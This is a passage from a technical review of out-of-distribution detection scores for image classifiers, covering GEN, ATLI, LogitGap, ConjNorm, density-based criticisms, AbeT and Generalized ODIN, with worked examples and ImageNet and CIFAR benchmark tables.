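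Taken over all K classes, the negated entropy is also a distance from the uniform distribution u, which gives every class the probability 1/K. For a concave function G, the Bregman divergence is the gap at p between G and the tangent drawn at u:

D(p‖u) = G(u) − G(p) + (p − u)ᵀ∇G(u)

G is symmetric in the classes, so at the uniform distribution every component of its gradient is the same number κ. The last term is then κ times the sum of the differences p_j − 1/K, which is zero because both distributions sum to one. The distance from uniform is therefore G(u) − G(p). Since G(u) is the same for every input, ranking inputs by −G(p) is the same as ranking them by this distance.

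The second constant, M, limits a side effect of the first. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 classes have a probability of one in a million each. Together they hold less than 0.1% of the probability, but with γ = 0.1 they add 226 to the entropy, while the other 100 classes can add at most 63. If the 900 probabilities fell to one in ten million, their contribution would drop to 180. Such changes in very small probabilities are largely random, and they would outweigh differences among the plausible classes.

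When the sum includes only the M largest probabilities, the score no longer exactly measures distance from the uniform distribution. With M = 100, a prediction spread evenly over all 1,000 classes scores −50 and one spread evenly over just 100 classes scores −63, so the uniform prediction does not get the lowest score, which would mark it as the least familiar.

### Two predictions with the same maximum

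The table shows two predictions from a three-class network, both with a top probability of 0.98. With γ = 0.1 and M = 3, the entropy is 0.675 + 0.630 + 0.630 = 1.94 for the first prediction and 0.675 + 0.675 + 0.398 = 1.75 for the second.

| Prediction | Softmax score | Negated Shannon entropy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.98 | −0.112 | −1.94 |
| (0.98, 0.0199, 0.0001) | 0.98 | −0.099 | −1.75 |

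GEN ranks the second prediction as more familiar because the network gives one class almost no probability. The softmax score is the same for both predictions. The energy score equals the largest logit minus the logarithm of the top probability, so it is also the same for both if their largest logits are equal.

With more classes, GEN can reverse the softmax ranking. Suppose a network with 100 classes splits nearly all the probability for an image equally between two dog breeds and gives each of the other 98 classes a probability of one in a million. The softmax score is 0.50 and GEN is −26. A second image gets a top probability of 0.98, with the remaining 0.02 spread evenly over 99 classes, and its GEN score is −43. GEN therefore ranks the dog image as more familiar than the second image, even though its softmax score is much lower.

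Real scores are about this size. In Liu, Lochman and Zach's histograms for Swin, a transformer network, most inputs score between −60 and −40. No single class can contribute more than 0.87 to the score's magnitude, so the top class accounts for at most about 2% of the total.

### Results on ImageNet

Liu, Lochman and Zach tested GEN on six pretrained ImageNet-1k classifiers: three convolutional networks (BiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50-D) and three transformers (Swin, DeiT and ViT-B/16). The OOD datasets were OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O, a set of photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to get badly wrong. The table gives averages over these four datasets.

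| Backbone | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy | AUROC, Shannon | AUROC, GEN | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | FPR95, GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 87.58 | 87.81 | 89.60 | 91.46 | 43.36 | 34.96 | 32.28 |
| BiT | 76.97 | 77.44 | 78.61 | 80.00 | 78.69 | 81.80 | 81.00 |
| RepVGG | 78.02 | 76.29 | 79.01 | 81.33 | 70.83 | 79.11 | 66.00 |
| ResNet-50-D | 77.99 | 71.25 | 78.82 | 82.75 | 68.10 | 78.01 | 62.08 |
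| DeiT | 79.44 | 72.81 | 80.61 | 84.61 | 66.22 | 69.88 | 59.68 |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.33 | 94.89 | 91.91 | 94.31 | 41.89 | 22.54 | 26.14 |

GEN has a higher AUROC than energy on five of the six backbones. Averaged over the last four, AUROC is 85.75% for GEN and 78.81% for energy. Part of that gap comes from energy's poor performance on RepVGG, ResNet-50-D and DeiT, where its AUROC is lower than that of the plain softmax score.

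One exception is ViT-B/16, where energy narrowly leads on all four datasets. On BiT, the softmax score has a lower FPR95 than GEN, even though its AUROC is three points worse. On Swin, GEN has a better AUROC than energy on ImageNet-O but a worse FPR95, at 54.0% compared with 45.9%.

Like the softmax score, GEN does not depend on the overall level of the logits. Its lead over energy, which does use that level, suggests that much of the softmax score's weakness comes from taking the maximum rather than from losing the level. The lead may partly reflect tuning, since Liu, Lochman and Zach chose GEN's constants to suit these data, while energy had only its default temperature of 1. But Shannon entropy has no constants, and it also beats energy on every backbone except ViT-B/16. On ViT-B/16, energy leads the softmax score by 5.6 AUROC points, and GEN recovers about nine-tenths of that lead without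 using the level.

Averaged over the six backbones, AUROC is 81.6% for the softmax score, 83.1% for Shannon entropy and 85.7% for GEN. Using the whole distribution accounts for about 1.5 points of the improvement over the softmax score, and GEN's formula, with its two adjustable constants, accounts for another 2.6.

GEN's large advantage over energy almost disappeared when each was combined with information from the features. ViM, a score that needs training data, combines energy with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training features. Its average AUROC was 90.5%. Liu, Lochman and Zach multiplied that same part by GEN instead and got an average of 90.6%.

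The advantage is also less clear on smaller datasets. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on networks trained on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet, with all constants chosen on ID data alone. GEN was among the best at finding the classifier's mistakes, but energy and MaxLogit performed best most consistently on near-OOD images with a convolutional network.

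### How the constants were chosen

Liu, Lochman and Zach varied M from 2 to 1,000 classes and γ from 0.1 to 0.9, and measured detection on the same classifiers and OOD datasets as in their main results. Using about 100 classes worked well in general, although detection with ViT-B/16 did not get worse with more. Lower values of γ did better on average, and the best value may be below 0.1, the lowest they tried.

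*GEN* acknowledges that evaluating directly on the test data, as the field usually does, is "not suitable for real applications". As a check, its supplement reports GEN's results with both constants kept fixed on SUN and Places, two collections of scene photographs, leaving out classes that overlap with ImageNet's.

| Average AUROC over six backbones | Softmax | Energy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four original datasets | 81.55 | 80.08 | 85.74 |
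| SUN and Places | 83.08 | 78.11 | 83.89 |

GEN still comes first, and its lead over energy is as large as before, but its lead over the softmax score shrinks from 4.2 points to 0.8. This may be because the constants fit the original four datasets too closely, or because scene photographs are unusual in some way. A result for Shannon entropy on the same scenes would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the supplement doesn't include one.

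Tuning on the test data may not inflate results much when a score has only one or two constants. Lee and Kang found that tuning a single constant on the test dataset itself raised AUROC on ImageNet by only about half a point. GEN also uses the same two constants for all six backbones and all the datasets, which limits how closely they can fit any one backbone or dataset.

GEN also depends on a less visible choice, the scale of the logits. Dividing the logits by a temperature, which can improve the calibration of the probabilities, changes every term in GEN. In the supplement's test, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowered GEN's AUROC from 91.5% to 87.2% and raised its FPR95 from 32% to 61%, while the softmax score's FPR95 improved from 43% to 37%. (The caption describes these figures as averages over six classifiers, but those at a temperature of 1 are Swin's.) A γ that works well for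 a network may therefore work poorly once that network is recalibrated.

### Choosing logits for each network

The low-ranked classes cause trouble for energy as well. When Liu, Lochman and Zach computed the energy score from only the largest logits, it improved on every backbone except ViT-B/16. Shijo and colleagues went further in 2025 and chose the logits separately for each network. Their score, ATLI (adaptive top-k logits integration), is

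s(x) = f′_1(x) + (1/|A|) Σ_{i∈A} a_i f′_i(x)

Here f′_i is the i-th largest logit, standardised by its mean and standard deviation over the training images. A is a set of ranks, such as the 12th or the 190th largest, and each a_i is +1 or −1.

Choosing A and the signs requires artificial outliers. Half are equal blends of two training images from different classes, and the rest are feature vectors drawn from the sparse outer region of a Gaussian fitted to the training features. Shijo and colleagues test how well the logit at each rank separates training images from these outliers, and keep the best 100 ranks. A rank gets a plus sign if its average logit is at least as high for the training images as for the outliers, and a minus sign otherwise.

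The signs matter because they differ among the older formulas. With the largest logit fixed, raising the other logits raises the energy score, lowers the softmax score, and leaves MaxLogit unchanged. The best treatment of the other logits depends on the backbone.

| FPR95 | Softmax | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.82 | 80.26 | 86.06 |
| MobileNetV3 | 74.95 | 66.39 | 64.33 |
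| Swin | 54.19 | 47.94 | 48.67 |

Shijo and colleagues confirmed the pattern by giving all the non-maximal logits the same sign and finding that a minus sign worked better for ResNet-50d and a plus sign for MobileNetV3. GEN always treats a wide spread of probability as evidence that an input is out-of-distribution, which may be why its AUROC on MobileNetV3 was lower than energy's (81.9% against 83.6%). On a larger ViT than the one in the GEN paper, GEN reached 88.9% and energy 81.4%, so energy's advantage on ViT-B/16 does not extend to all vision transformers.

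Averaged over six backbones and six OOD datasets, ATLI's FPR95 was 47.8%, compared with 50.5% for GEN and 56.4% for energy. Its AUROC was 86.9%, 1.5 points above GEN's. It is less certain how much of this improvement comes from adapting to each network. Using the 10th to 80th largest logits for every network gave nearly the same average AUROC, 86.8%, and a higher AUROC than ATLI on three of the six backbones, but its average FPR95 was worse, at 50.2%. Shijo and colleagues picked that fixed range after looking at results on real OOD data, so it is not a neutral baseline.

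The procedure worked almost as well with 1,000 training images as with 100,000. It is much more sensitive to the kind of artificial outlier used. With the Gaussian feature vectors alone, average AUROC fell to 77.2%, and on ResNet-50d it was 51.4%, close to chance.

### LogitGap

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes a simpler score, LogitGap. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest, it is the average distance from the largest logit to the next N − 1:

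s(x) = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j=2}^{N} (f_1(x) − f_j(x))

The motivation for GEN is that familiar inputs tend to have a higher largest logit and lower other logits than unfamiliar inputs. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the largest logit averaged 9.0 on in-distribution images and 5.5 on SVHN, while the other logits averaged −0.1 on in-distribution images and 0.8 on SVHN.

LogitGap can be computed from the softmax probabilities alone, because f_1 − f_j equals log(p_1/p_j), so the paper is misleading when it presents LogitGap as a way to keep information that the softmax destroys. To show that the softmax score misses real differences, the paper compares the logits (0.5596, −0.9808, −0.9808) and (0.9783, −0.6311, −0.4976), which both give a top probability of 0.70. But their LogitGap scores are 1.540 and 1.543, so LogitGap barely separates them either.

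When the temperature T of the softmax score is very high, the top probability is approximately (1 + (f_1 − f̄)/T)/K, where f̄ is the average logit, so the score ranks inputs in nearly the same order as LogitGap over all K classes. The LogitGap paper's theorem that LogitGap has a lower false positive rate than the softmax score applies only to temperatures above 2(K − 1), or 1,998 for ImageNet-1k, where the two rankings nearly coincide.

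As γ nears zero, GEN also comes close to measuring a gap between logits. Each term p^γ(1 − p)^γ is then close to 1 + γ log p + γ log(1 − p), and −log p_j is the energy score minus the logit f_j. GEN therefore ranks inputs by the energy score minus the average of the top M logits, plus a term that grows as the top probability approaches one. This similarity supports the conclusion drawn from GEN's results, since both scores improve on the maximum without using the level of the logits.

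The main tests of LogitGap used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with the class names. With ImageNet-1k as ID data and three sets of unfamiliar objects as OOD data, LogitGap had an average AUROC of 79.2%, compared with 77.2% for the softmax score and 74.8% for energy. The gains were smaller on conventional classifiers. On CIFAR-10, LogitGap's AUROC was 90.6%, compared with 90.3% for GEN and 89.8% for the softmax score. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k, LogitGap and the softmax score had nearly the same AUROC (84.7% and 84.6%), though LogitGap's FPR95 was 1.5 points lower.

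In a small audio test with 25 in-distribution and 25 out-of-distribution sound classes, LogitGap had a lower FPR95 than GEN (17.5% versus 24.1%). Restricting the softmax score to the same top five logits did not improve it, so dropping the smaller logits is not enough to explain LogitGap's advantage.

By default, N is 20% of the number of classes. An alternative rule needs no real OOD data. It creates artificial outliers from 100 ID images by mixing the features of pairs from different classes and adding noise. It then picks the N for which the average of the second to N-th logits is highest on these outliers relative to the ID images. For CLIP on ImageNet-1k, the rule gave N = 88. Choosing N with real OOD datasets would have given values between 90 and 110, which changed FPR95 by at most 0.35 points. But the rule has its own settings, including the amount of noise, which the paper sets to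 0.8 for 100 or 1,000 classes and to zero for 10 or 20.

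## ConjNorm: a density with an adjustable norm

GEN improves on the softmax score without estimating how common an input is. ConjNorm, which Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024, does estimate this, by modelling the distribution of the network's features. One constant, p, changes the shape of the modelled distribution. ConjNorm builds on GEM, which models the same features with a shape fixed in advance.

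### GEM's Gaussian assumption

GEM, as described earlier, puts Mahalanobis distances into the energy formula in place of logits. Writing z for the feature vector φ(x), the score is

s(x) = log Σ_k exp(−½ (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k))

with the same class means and shared covariance as the Mahalanobis score. Its match with the log density of Gaussian features also requires the classes to be equally common. If they are not, Morteza and Li restore the match by adding a weight for each class.

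In practice GEM ranks inputs almost exactly as the Mahalanobis score does. Summing over all K classes instead of taking the nearest adds at most log K, or 4.6 for 100 classes. Half the squared distance from a Gaussian vector to its own mean averages half the number of features, or 171 for a network with 342 features, so adding at most 4.6 rarely changes the order. On ImageNet-1k with a ResNet-50, however, Peng and colleagues report an FPR95 of 59.0% for GEM and 87.4% for the Mahalanobis score. This gap is hard to explain by the formulas alone, so their two baselines probably differ in other ways too.

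The evidence for the Gaussian assumption is weak. Morteza and Li cite earlier work by Lee and colleagues and show a two-dimensional UMAP map of a CIFAR-10 network's features. UMAP can show that the classes form separate clusters, but it distorts distances, so it can't show whether each cluster is Gaussian. Peng and colleagues object that GEM imposes the assumption with no guarantee that it holds. In their toy example, GEM follows the true density of a mixture of two Gaussians but departs from it noticeably when the mixture includes a gamma distribution, which is skewed. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also object to restrictive assumptions. Their score uses no density and instead measures how much a test input increases the diversity of the ID features.

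Even a correct Gaussian model does not guarantee good detection. Morteza and Li simulated Gaussian classes with a variance of 1 in every direction and means 10 units from the centre of the OOD data. FPR95 rose with the number of classes, and also as the number of features grew from 100 to 1,000. With 100 features, the squared distance to a class mean averages 100 for ID points, with a standard deviation of about 14, and 200 for OOD points. With 1,000 features, the averages are 1,000 and 1,100 and the ID standard deviation is about 45, so the two groups overlap much more.

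### From a norm to a density

Peng and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a broader set of distributions called an exponential family. Its members have densities of the form

p(z | k) = exp(zᵀη_k − ψ(η_k)) p₀(z)

The vector η_k differs between classes, the function p₀ is the same for all of them, and the cumulant function ψ makes each density integrate to one. Different choices of ψ give Gaussian, Poisson, exponential and many other distributions.

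Fitting η_k directly would require an integral over the whole feature space. A theorem offers a way round this by rewriting the density in terms of a distance from the class mean. The distance is a Bregman divergence, which appeared in the discussion of GEN as the gap between a function and its tangent. For a convex function F, the divergence of z from μ is

d(z, μ) = F(z) − F(μ) − (z − μ)ᵀ∇F(μ)

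If F(z) is half the squared length of z, the Bregman divergence is half the squared Euclidean distance. *Clustering with Bregman Divergences* (Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues, 2005) proved that every regular exponential family has exactly one matching Bregman divergence. The matching F is the conjugate of ψ, meaning that F(z) is the largest value of zᵀη − ψ(η) over all η.

ConjNorm takes ψ to be half the square of a p-norm. The p-norm of a vector is (Σ_i |η_i|^p)^(1/p), which is ordinary length when p = 2. The conjugate then has the same form with a different exponent:

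ψ(η) = ½‖η‖_p²  and  F(z) = ½‖z‖_q²,  where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Substituting this F gives the divergence

d(z, μ_k) = ½‖z‖_q² + ½‖μ_k‖_q² − zᵀ∇(½‖μ_k‖_q²)

and the modelled density of the features is

p(z) = (1/K) Σ_k exp(−d(z, μ_k)) / Φ(k)

where Φ(k) is the partition function of class k, the integral of exp(−d(z, μ_k)) over all z. ConjNorm estimates Φ(k) for each class, whereas the energy score has to assume that it is the same for all of them.

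To see what p does, suppose a network has two features and a class has the mean (4, 0), so its images usually activate the first feature strongly and the second not at all. At p = 2, q is also 2 and the divergence is half the squared distance to the mean. At p = 2.5, q = 2.5/1.5 = 5/3. For this mean, ½‖μ‖_q² is 8 and its gradient is (4, 0) for any q, so the divergence is ½‖z‖_q² + 8 − 4z₁.

For z = (4, 1) and p = 2, ‖z‖² = 17, and the divergence is 8.5 + 8 − 16 = 0.5. At p = 2.5, ‖z‖_q² = (4^(5/3) + 1)^(6/5) = 11.08^1.2 = 17.92, and the divergence is 8.96 + 8 − 16 = 0.96. The table adds two other points and a value of p below 2.

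| Feature vector | p = 1.5 | p = 2 | p = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (4, 1) | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| (4, 2) | 0.65 | 2.00 | 3.11 |

The first two points are the same Euclidean distance from the mean. Activity in the normally silent feature counts for more than an equal change in the active one when p is above 2, and for less when p is below 2.

The case p = 2 corresponds to a Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction. This is more restricted than GEM's Gaussian, which has a full covariance matrix estimated from the training data. ConjNorm therefore starts from a simpler model than GEM and makes it flexible in a different way, by varying p, rather than generalizing GEM.

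### The term that the derivation leaves out

The theorem contains a factor that is missing from ConjNorm's density. In full, it is

p(z | k) = exp(−d(z, μ_k)) b(z),  where b(z) = exp(F(z)) p₀(z)

The factor b(z) depends on the input but not on the class. Peng and colleagues omit it because, they say, it does not depend on z, but in their theorem they state only that it does not depend on the class mean. In their appendix, they assume that b(z) is constant.

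Omitting b(z) does no harm in a classifier or a clustering algorithm, because both compare classes for the same input, and Banerjee and colleagues show that the factor then cancels. A detector compares different inputs, so the factor cancels only if it is constant. It is constant for Gaussians with a fixed variance, but in general it varies with the input. For example, for the exponential distribution with mean 1, whose density is exp(−x), the divergence is x − log x − 1 and b(x) = 1/(ex).

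| x | True density | exp(−d), without b | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 3.68 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.18 |

The true density is highest at x = 0.1. Without b, that point gets the lowest score of the three.

A deeper problem with the choice of ψ is that, with two or more features, the exponential family ConjNorm starts from exists only when p = 2. Banerjee and colleagues note that the cumulant function of a regular exponential family must be infinitely differentiable, and ½‖η‖_p² is not infinitely differentiable at the origin for any other p. Also, along any line through the origin, ½‖η‖_p² grows with the square of the distance, as a Gaussian's cumulant function does. A distribution that is Gaussian in every direction is itself Gaussian, so its cumulant function is a quadratic form, and ½‖η‖_p² is a quadratic form only when p = 2.

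The score is still well defined despite this objection, because the integral of exp(−d(z, μ_k)) is finite for any p above 1, and dividing by it gives a proper density. But the theorem no longer gives a reason to prefer this density to any other bell-shaped curve around the class means, so ConjNorm has to be justified by how well it detects OOD inputs.

Peng and colleagues offer one experiment in support of the theorem. On CIFAR-100, they fixed p at 2.5 or 3 and varied q separately. Values of q that satisfied 1/p + 1/q = 1 tended to do better, and beat q = 2 by nearly 10 points of FPR95. But the divergence formula contains q and not p, and Banerjee and colleagues prove that the plain average is the best centre for a class under every Bregman divergence, so it is unclear what stays the same when p is fixed. The experiment may show only that some values of q work better than 2.

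### Estimating the partition function

The integral Φ(k) runs over a space with hundreds of dimensions, so nobody can compute it on a grid. Peng and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for such integrals. It draws n points z_i from a known density p_o and averages the function at each point, divided by the density there:

Φ(k) ≈ (1/n) Σ_i exp(−d(z_i, μ_k)) / p_o(z_i)

The division corrects for some regions supplying more points than others. If p_o is positive wherever the function is, the estimate is correct on average.

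ConjNorm sets p_o to "a uniform distribution over the training ID data" and reports that a 10% sample is enough. This distribution gives every training image the same probability, so it is not uniform over the feature space. Samples are denser where training features are denser, and a constant p_o does not correct for that. The result therefore estimates, up to a constant, the average of exp(−d(z, μ_k)) over the training data, not its integral over the feature space. Correcting it would require dividing by the density of the training features, which is what ConjNorm is meant to estimate.

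The difference matters even at p = 2. Suppose there is one feature and two equally common classes, far apart, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. The function exp(−d) is a bell curve of the same width for both classes, so its integral is √(2π) ≈ 2.51 in each case. Its average over the training data is 0.45 for the narrow class and 0.22 for the wide one. Dividing by these averages makes the modelled density at the centre of the narrow class half that at the centre of the wide class, but the true density is four times as high at the narrow centre as at the wide one. Without Φ, the two modelled densities would be equal, which is closer to the true ratio.

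This mistaken estimate may still help detection. Dividing by the training average raises the scores of classes whose images lie far from their mean, so a single threshold rejects fewer ID images from those classes. Guarrera and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class for much the same reason. Peng and colleagues found that detection was about as good with a 10% sample of the training data as with all of it, and still competitive with 1%. This suggests the average is stable, but doesn't show that it equals the integral.

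### Detection results

The main experiments used two convolutional networks, DenseNet-101 for the two CIFAR datasets and MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, for ImageNet-1k. The CIFAR averages cover the same six OOD datasets as the energy paper, and the ImageNet averages cover iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. The table compares ConjNorm with energy and GEM, with ASH, which removes many of the features before computing the energy score, and with KNN, which measures the distance to nearby training features.

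| FPR95 / AUROC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 26.55 / 94.57 | 68.45 / 81.19 | 62.39 / 84.91 |
| GEM | 29.56 / 92.14 | 49.31 / 86.45 | 59.39 / 80.25 |
| KNN | 17.43 / 96.74 | 41.52 / 88.74 | 45.30 / 86.51 |
| ASH | 15.05 / 96.61 | 41.40 / 90.02 | 38.67 / 90.95 |
| ConjNorm | 13.92 / 97.15 | 28.27 / 92.50 | 37.04 / 89.98 |

ConjNorm has the lowest FPR95 in all three columns, but it beats ASH by a wide margin only on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, its AUROC is about a point lower than ASH's. Removing features first, as ASH does, and then applying ConjNorm lowered FPR95 on ImageNet to 28.31%, so the two methods seem to improve different things.

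Some of the figures in the paper's text are misleading. The text gives ConjNorm's FPR95 on ImageNet with MobileNetV2 as 21.51%, but the table gives 37.04%. The four results in the table do average 37.04%, so the text appears to be wrong. The abstract says that ConjNorm beats "the current best method" by up to 13.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 28.19 on ImageNet. Both figures are gaps to KNN, which was not the best rival in either case. On CIFAR-100, ASH was slightly better than KNN. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ConjNorm reached 26.49% and KNN 54.68%, but the best rival was ReAct, which caps large feature values before computing the energy. It reached 31.43%, about 5 points behind ConjNorm.

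The gains also depend on the kind of OOD data. For models trained on CIFAR-100, energy had an FPR95 between 70% and 85% on the resized LSUN images, iSUN and Textures, while ConjNorm had about 20% on all three. On Places365 and the cropped LSUN images, ConjNorm was about a percentage point worse than energy. Peng and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 on four sets of OOD images that resemble the training classes more closely. Average FPR95 was 78.1% for ConjNorm, 81.1% for KNN and 83.8% for energy. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, KNN did slightly better than ConjNorm (83.3% against 84.9%).

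The density formula treats all classes as equally common. To test whether this matters, Peng and colleagues trained a network on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class had 50 times as many images as the smallest. ConjNorm's FPR95 was 52.0%, still below KNN's 58.1%. Computing the score from balanced training data, with the same network, lowered ConjNorm's FPR95 to 48.5%.

It is hard to tell how much of ConjNorm's 21-point lead over GEM on CIFAR-100 comes from the adjustable norm. The norm accounts for roughly 10 points if the experiment that varied q is treated as a comparison with the plain Gaussian case. The rest would come from not estimating a covariance matrix and from using class averages in place of Φ(k). The first of these is plausible because Li and colleagues found that detection improved as they replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix.

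### How p was chosen

On both CIFAR datasets, FPR95 was lowest for some p between 2 and 3. Because p = 2 was not the best value, Peng and colleagues argue that the Gaussian assumption is too narrow. The comparison is evidence against a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, but GEM assumes a different Gaussian.

According to the appendix, the main results use p = 2.2 for CIFAR-10, 2.5 for CIFAR-100, 1.8 for ImageNet with MobileNetV2 and 1.5 for ImageNet with ResNet-50. Both ImageNet values are below the Gaussian case, p = 2, so the range from 2 to 3 does not carry over to ImageNet. In the two-feature example, lowering p from 2.5 to 1.5 cuts the divergence of (4, 1) from 0.96 to 0.08, so the best settings for CIFAR-100 and for ImageNet with ResNet-50 treat normally silent features in opposite ways. The two ImageNet networks use different values despite having the same training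 data, which suggests that p has to suit the network as well as the dataset.

Peng and colleagues searched for p between 1 and 3 using Tiny ImageNet as auxiliary OOD data, after removing images whose labels matched an ID class. ConjNorm therefore needs outlier data as well as ID training data, but only to set p. Tiny ImageNet was not among the test sets, so this is fairer than tuning on the test images. It is unclear how this worked for the ImageNet-1k experiments, because Tiny ImageNet consists of shrunken ImageNet images, and removing the matching classes should have left few, if any.

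Choosing p by how well the score separates ID images from Tiny ImageNet also fits poorly with the aim of estimating a density, because it finds a good detector whether or not its density is accurate. To find the p that best describes the ID features, one would compare the likelihood each version of the model assigns to held-out ID images. This requires a correct Φ(k) but no outliers. Peng and colleagues list the manual search for p as a limitation of the method.

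### Is low density the right target?

ConjNorm and GEM both take it for granted that the true density would be the ideal score. Le Lan and Dinh, in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, deny this even for a density known exactly. Their objection is the dependence on coordinates mentioned earlier, which the change-of-variables formula makes exact. If an invertible function f turns x into a new coordinate f(x), the density at the new point is

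p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

With several dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces f′(x).

Suppose a pixel's brightness x ranges from 0 to 1 with density 2x, so dark pixels look unusual. A camera could equally well record x² or x⁴, since either can be converted back to x without loss.

| Recorded quantity | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
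| x² | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

The pixels are the same in every row, and so is the probability of any set of them. But the dark pixel has the lower density in the first row and the higher density in the third. In the second row every pixel has the same density, so a density score could not flag anything. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any ranking of the inputs, some invertible change of coordinates produces a density with that ranking. In two or more dimensions, some changes can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution.

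Even within one set of coordinates, rare points do not always have low density. Le Lan and Dinh describe an image whose pixels are nearly all shades of black, with a few white ones. The white pixels stand out to a viewer, but their colours occupy such a small volume that they have the same density as the black ones. A density score flags a particular dark grey instead.

The problem remains when a network's features are the coordinates, because the features are one representation among many. ConjNorm is more sensitive to the choice of representation than a true density would be. Rotating the feature vectors, and rotating the last layer's weights to match, leaves every logit unchanged. The ranking by true density also stays the same, because rotation preserves volume, and so does GEM's ranking. ConjNorm's ranking can change, because a q-norm depends on the direction of the axes. In the two-feature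 example at p = 2.5, the points (5, 0) and (4, 1) have divergences of 0.50 and 0.96. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the divergences are 0.57 and 0.39, so the order reverses. There is a reason to use the network's own axes, since ReLU acts on each feature separately and so gives individual features some meaning. But this reason relies on an assumption about networks that doesn't follow from the properties of density.

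*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) replies that models give house numbers a high density because they estimate the true density badly. It argues that sampling from the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number. The true density of a house number would then be zero in any coordinates, so the true density would separate the two datasets perfectly. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images would make every density positive, and that it is not known in general whether anomalies have zero density. The reply is also of limited help to ConjNorm, whose modelled density is positive everywhere. ConjNorm ranks OOD inputs by comparing small positive densities, and a change of coordinates can reorder them.

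*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) offers another reply. It keeps the density model but uses the gradient of the log density with respect to the model's parameters for detection. A change of coordinates adds a term to the log density that depends on the input but not on the parameters, so that term disappears from the gradient.

Le Lan and Dinh favour dividing the density by a second density, the background, which describes where anomalies might come from. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In the brightness example, with a background that is uniform in x, the ratios are 0.2 and 1.8 whichever quantity the camera records. A plain density score is equivalent to a ratio whose background is uniform in the data's own coordinates. Using the ratio requires guessing how anomalies are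 distributed. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that some such assumption is unavoidable, because every score does no better than chance on some OOD distributions. Choosing p with Tiny ImageNet adds a guess of this kind to ConjNorm, though the guess can change only the norm.

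## AbeT: a temperature learned for each input

GEN's exponent, ConjNorm's p and the energy score's temperature are the same for every input. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, make the temperature a function of the input instead. Their score, AbeT, uses a temperature that the network learns to predict while it learns to classify, using only ID data.

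### What temperature does to the energy score

The table gives the energy score, T log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T), for two invented inputs to a three-class network. The first input has one large logit, and the second has three equal, moderate logits.

| T | Logits (8, 1, 0) | Logits (5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.00 | 5.11 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 6.10 |
| 10 | 14.66 | 15.99 |
| 100 | 112.93 | 114.86 |

At low temperatures, the first input looks more familiar because it has the larger maximum logit. By T = 10, the second does, because its average logit is higher (5 versus 3).

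Liu and colleagues kept T = 1 for an ordinary classifier because higher values made detection worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) recommends a large T for a network trained with outlier data. The scores of OOD inputs then cluster at the low end, and a large T widens the gap between them and the scores of ID inputs. The best constant T therefore depends on how the network was trained.

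### Generalized ODIN

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, wanted a version of ODIN, the temperature-based score, that needs no OOD examples for tuning. They start from the observation that a classifier's probabilities are conditional on the input being in-distribution:

p(y | ID, x) = p(y, ID | x) / p(ID | x)

Suppose an unfamiliar image has a 10% chance of being in-distribution and a 9% chance of being an in-distribution frog. Both numbers are low, but the second divided by the first is 90%, so the classifier looks confident.

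Hsu and colleagues build the same quotient into the network. Each logit becomes f_k(x) = h_k(x)/g(x), where h_k measures how well the features match class k. The divisor g(x) comes from one extra linear layer on the features, followed by batch normalisation and a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The network trains with the usual cross-entropy loss, and afterwards either the largest h_k or g can serve as the score. The loss does not force g to equal the probability of being in-distribution. Hsu and colleagues rely on the network's structure to encourage this, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to learn that probability without OOD data.

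In the most robust version, h_k is the cosine similarity between the features and a learned vector for class k, and the score is the largest h_k. This version also alters the input as ODIN does, by an amount chosen on ID images. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with SVHN as OOD data, FPR95 was 23%, compared with 81% for the softmax score and 57% for a Mahalanobis score that also used no OOD data.

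The results were less favourable in a test on DomainNet, which has the same object classes in several visual styles. Hsu and colleagues trained a network on photographs of half the classes.

| AUROC (%) | Softmax score | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1 | 69.8 |
| Sketches of known classes | 75.5 | 84.5 |
| Quick drawings of known classes | 78.8 | 96.9 |

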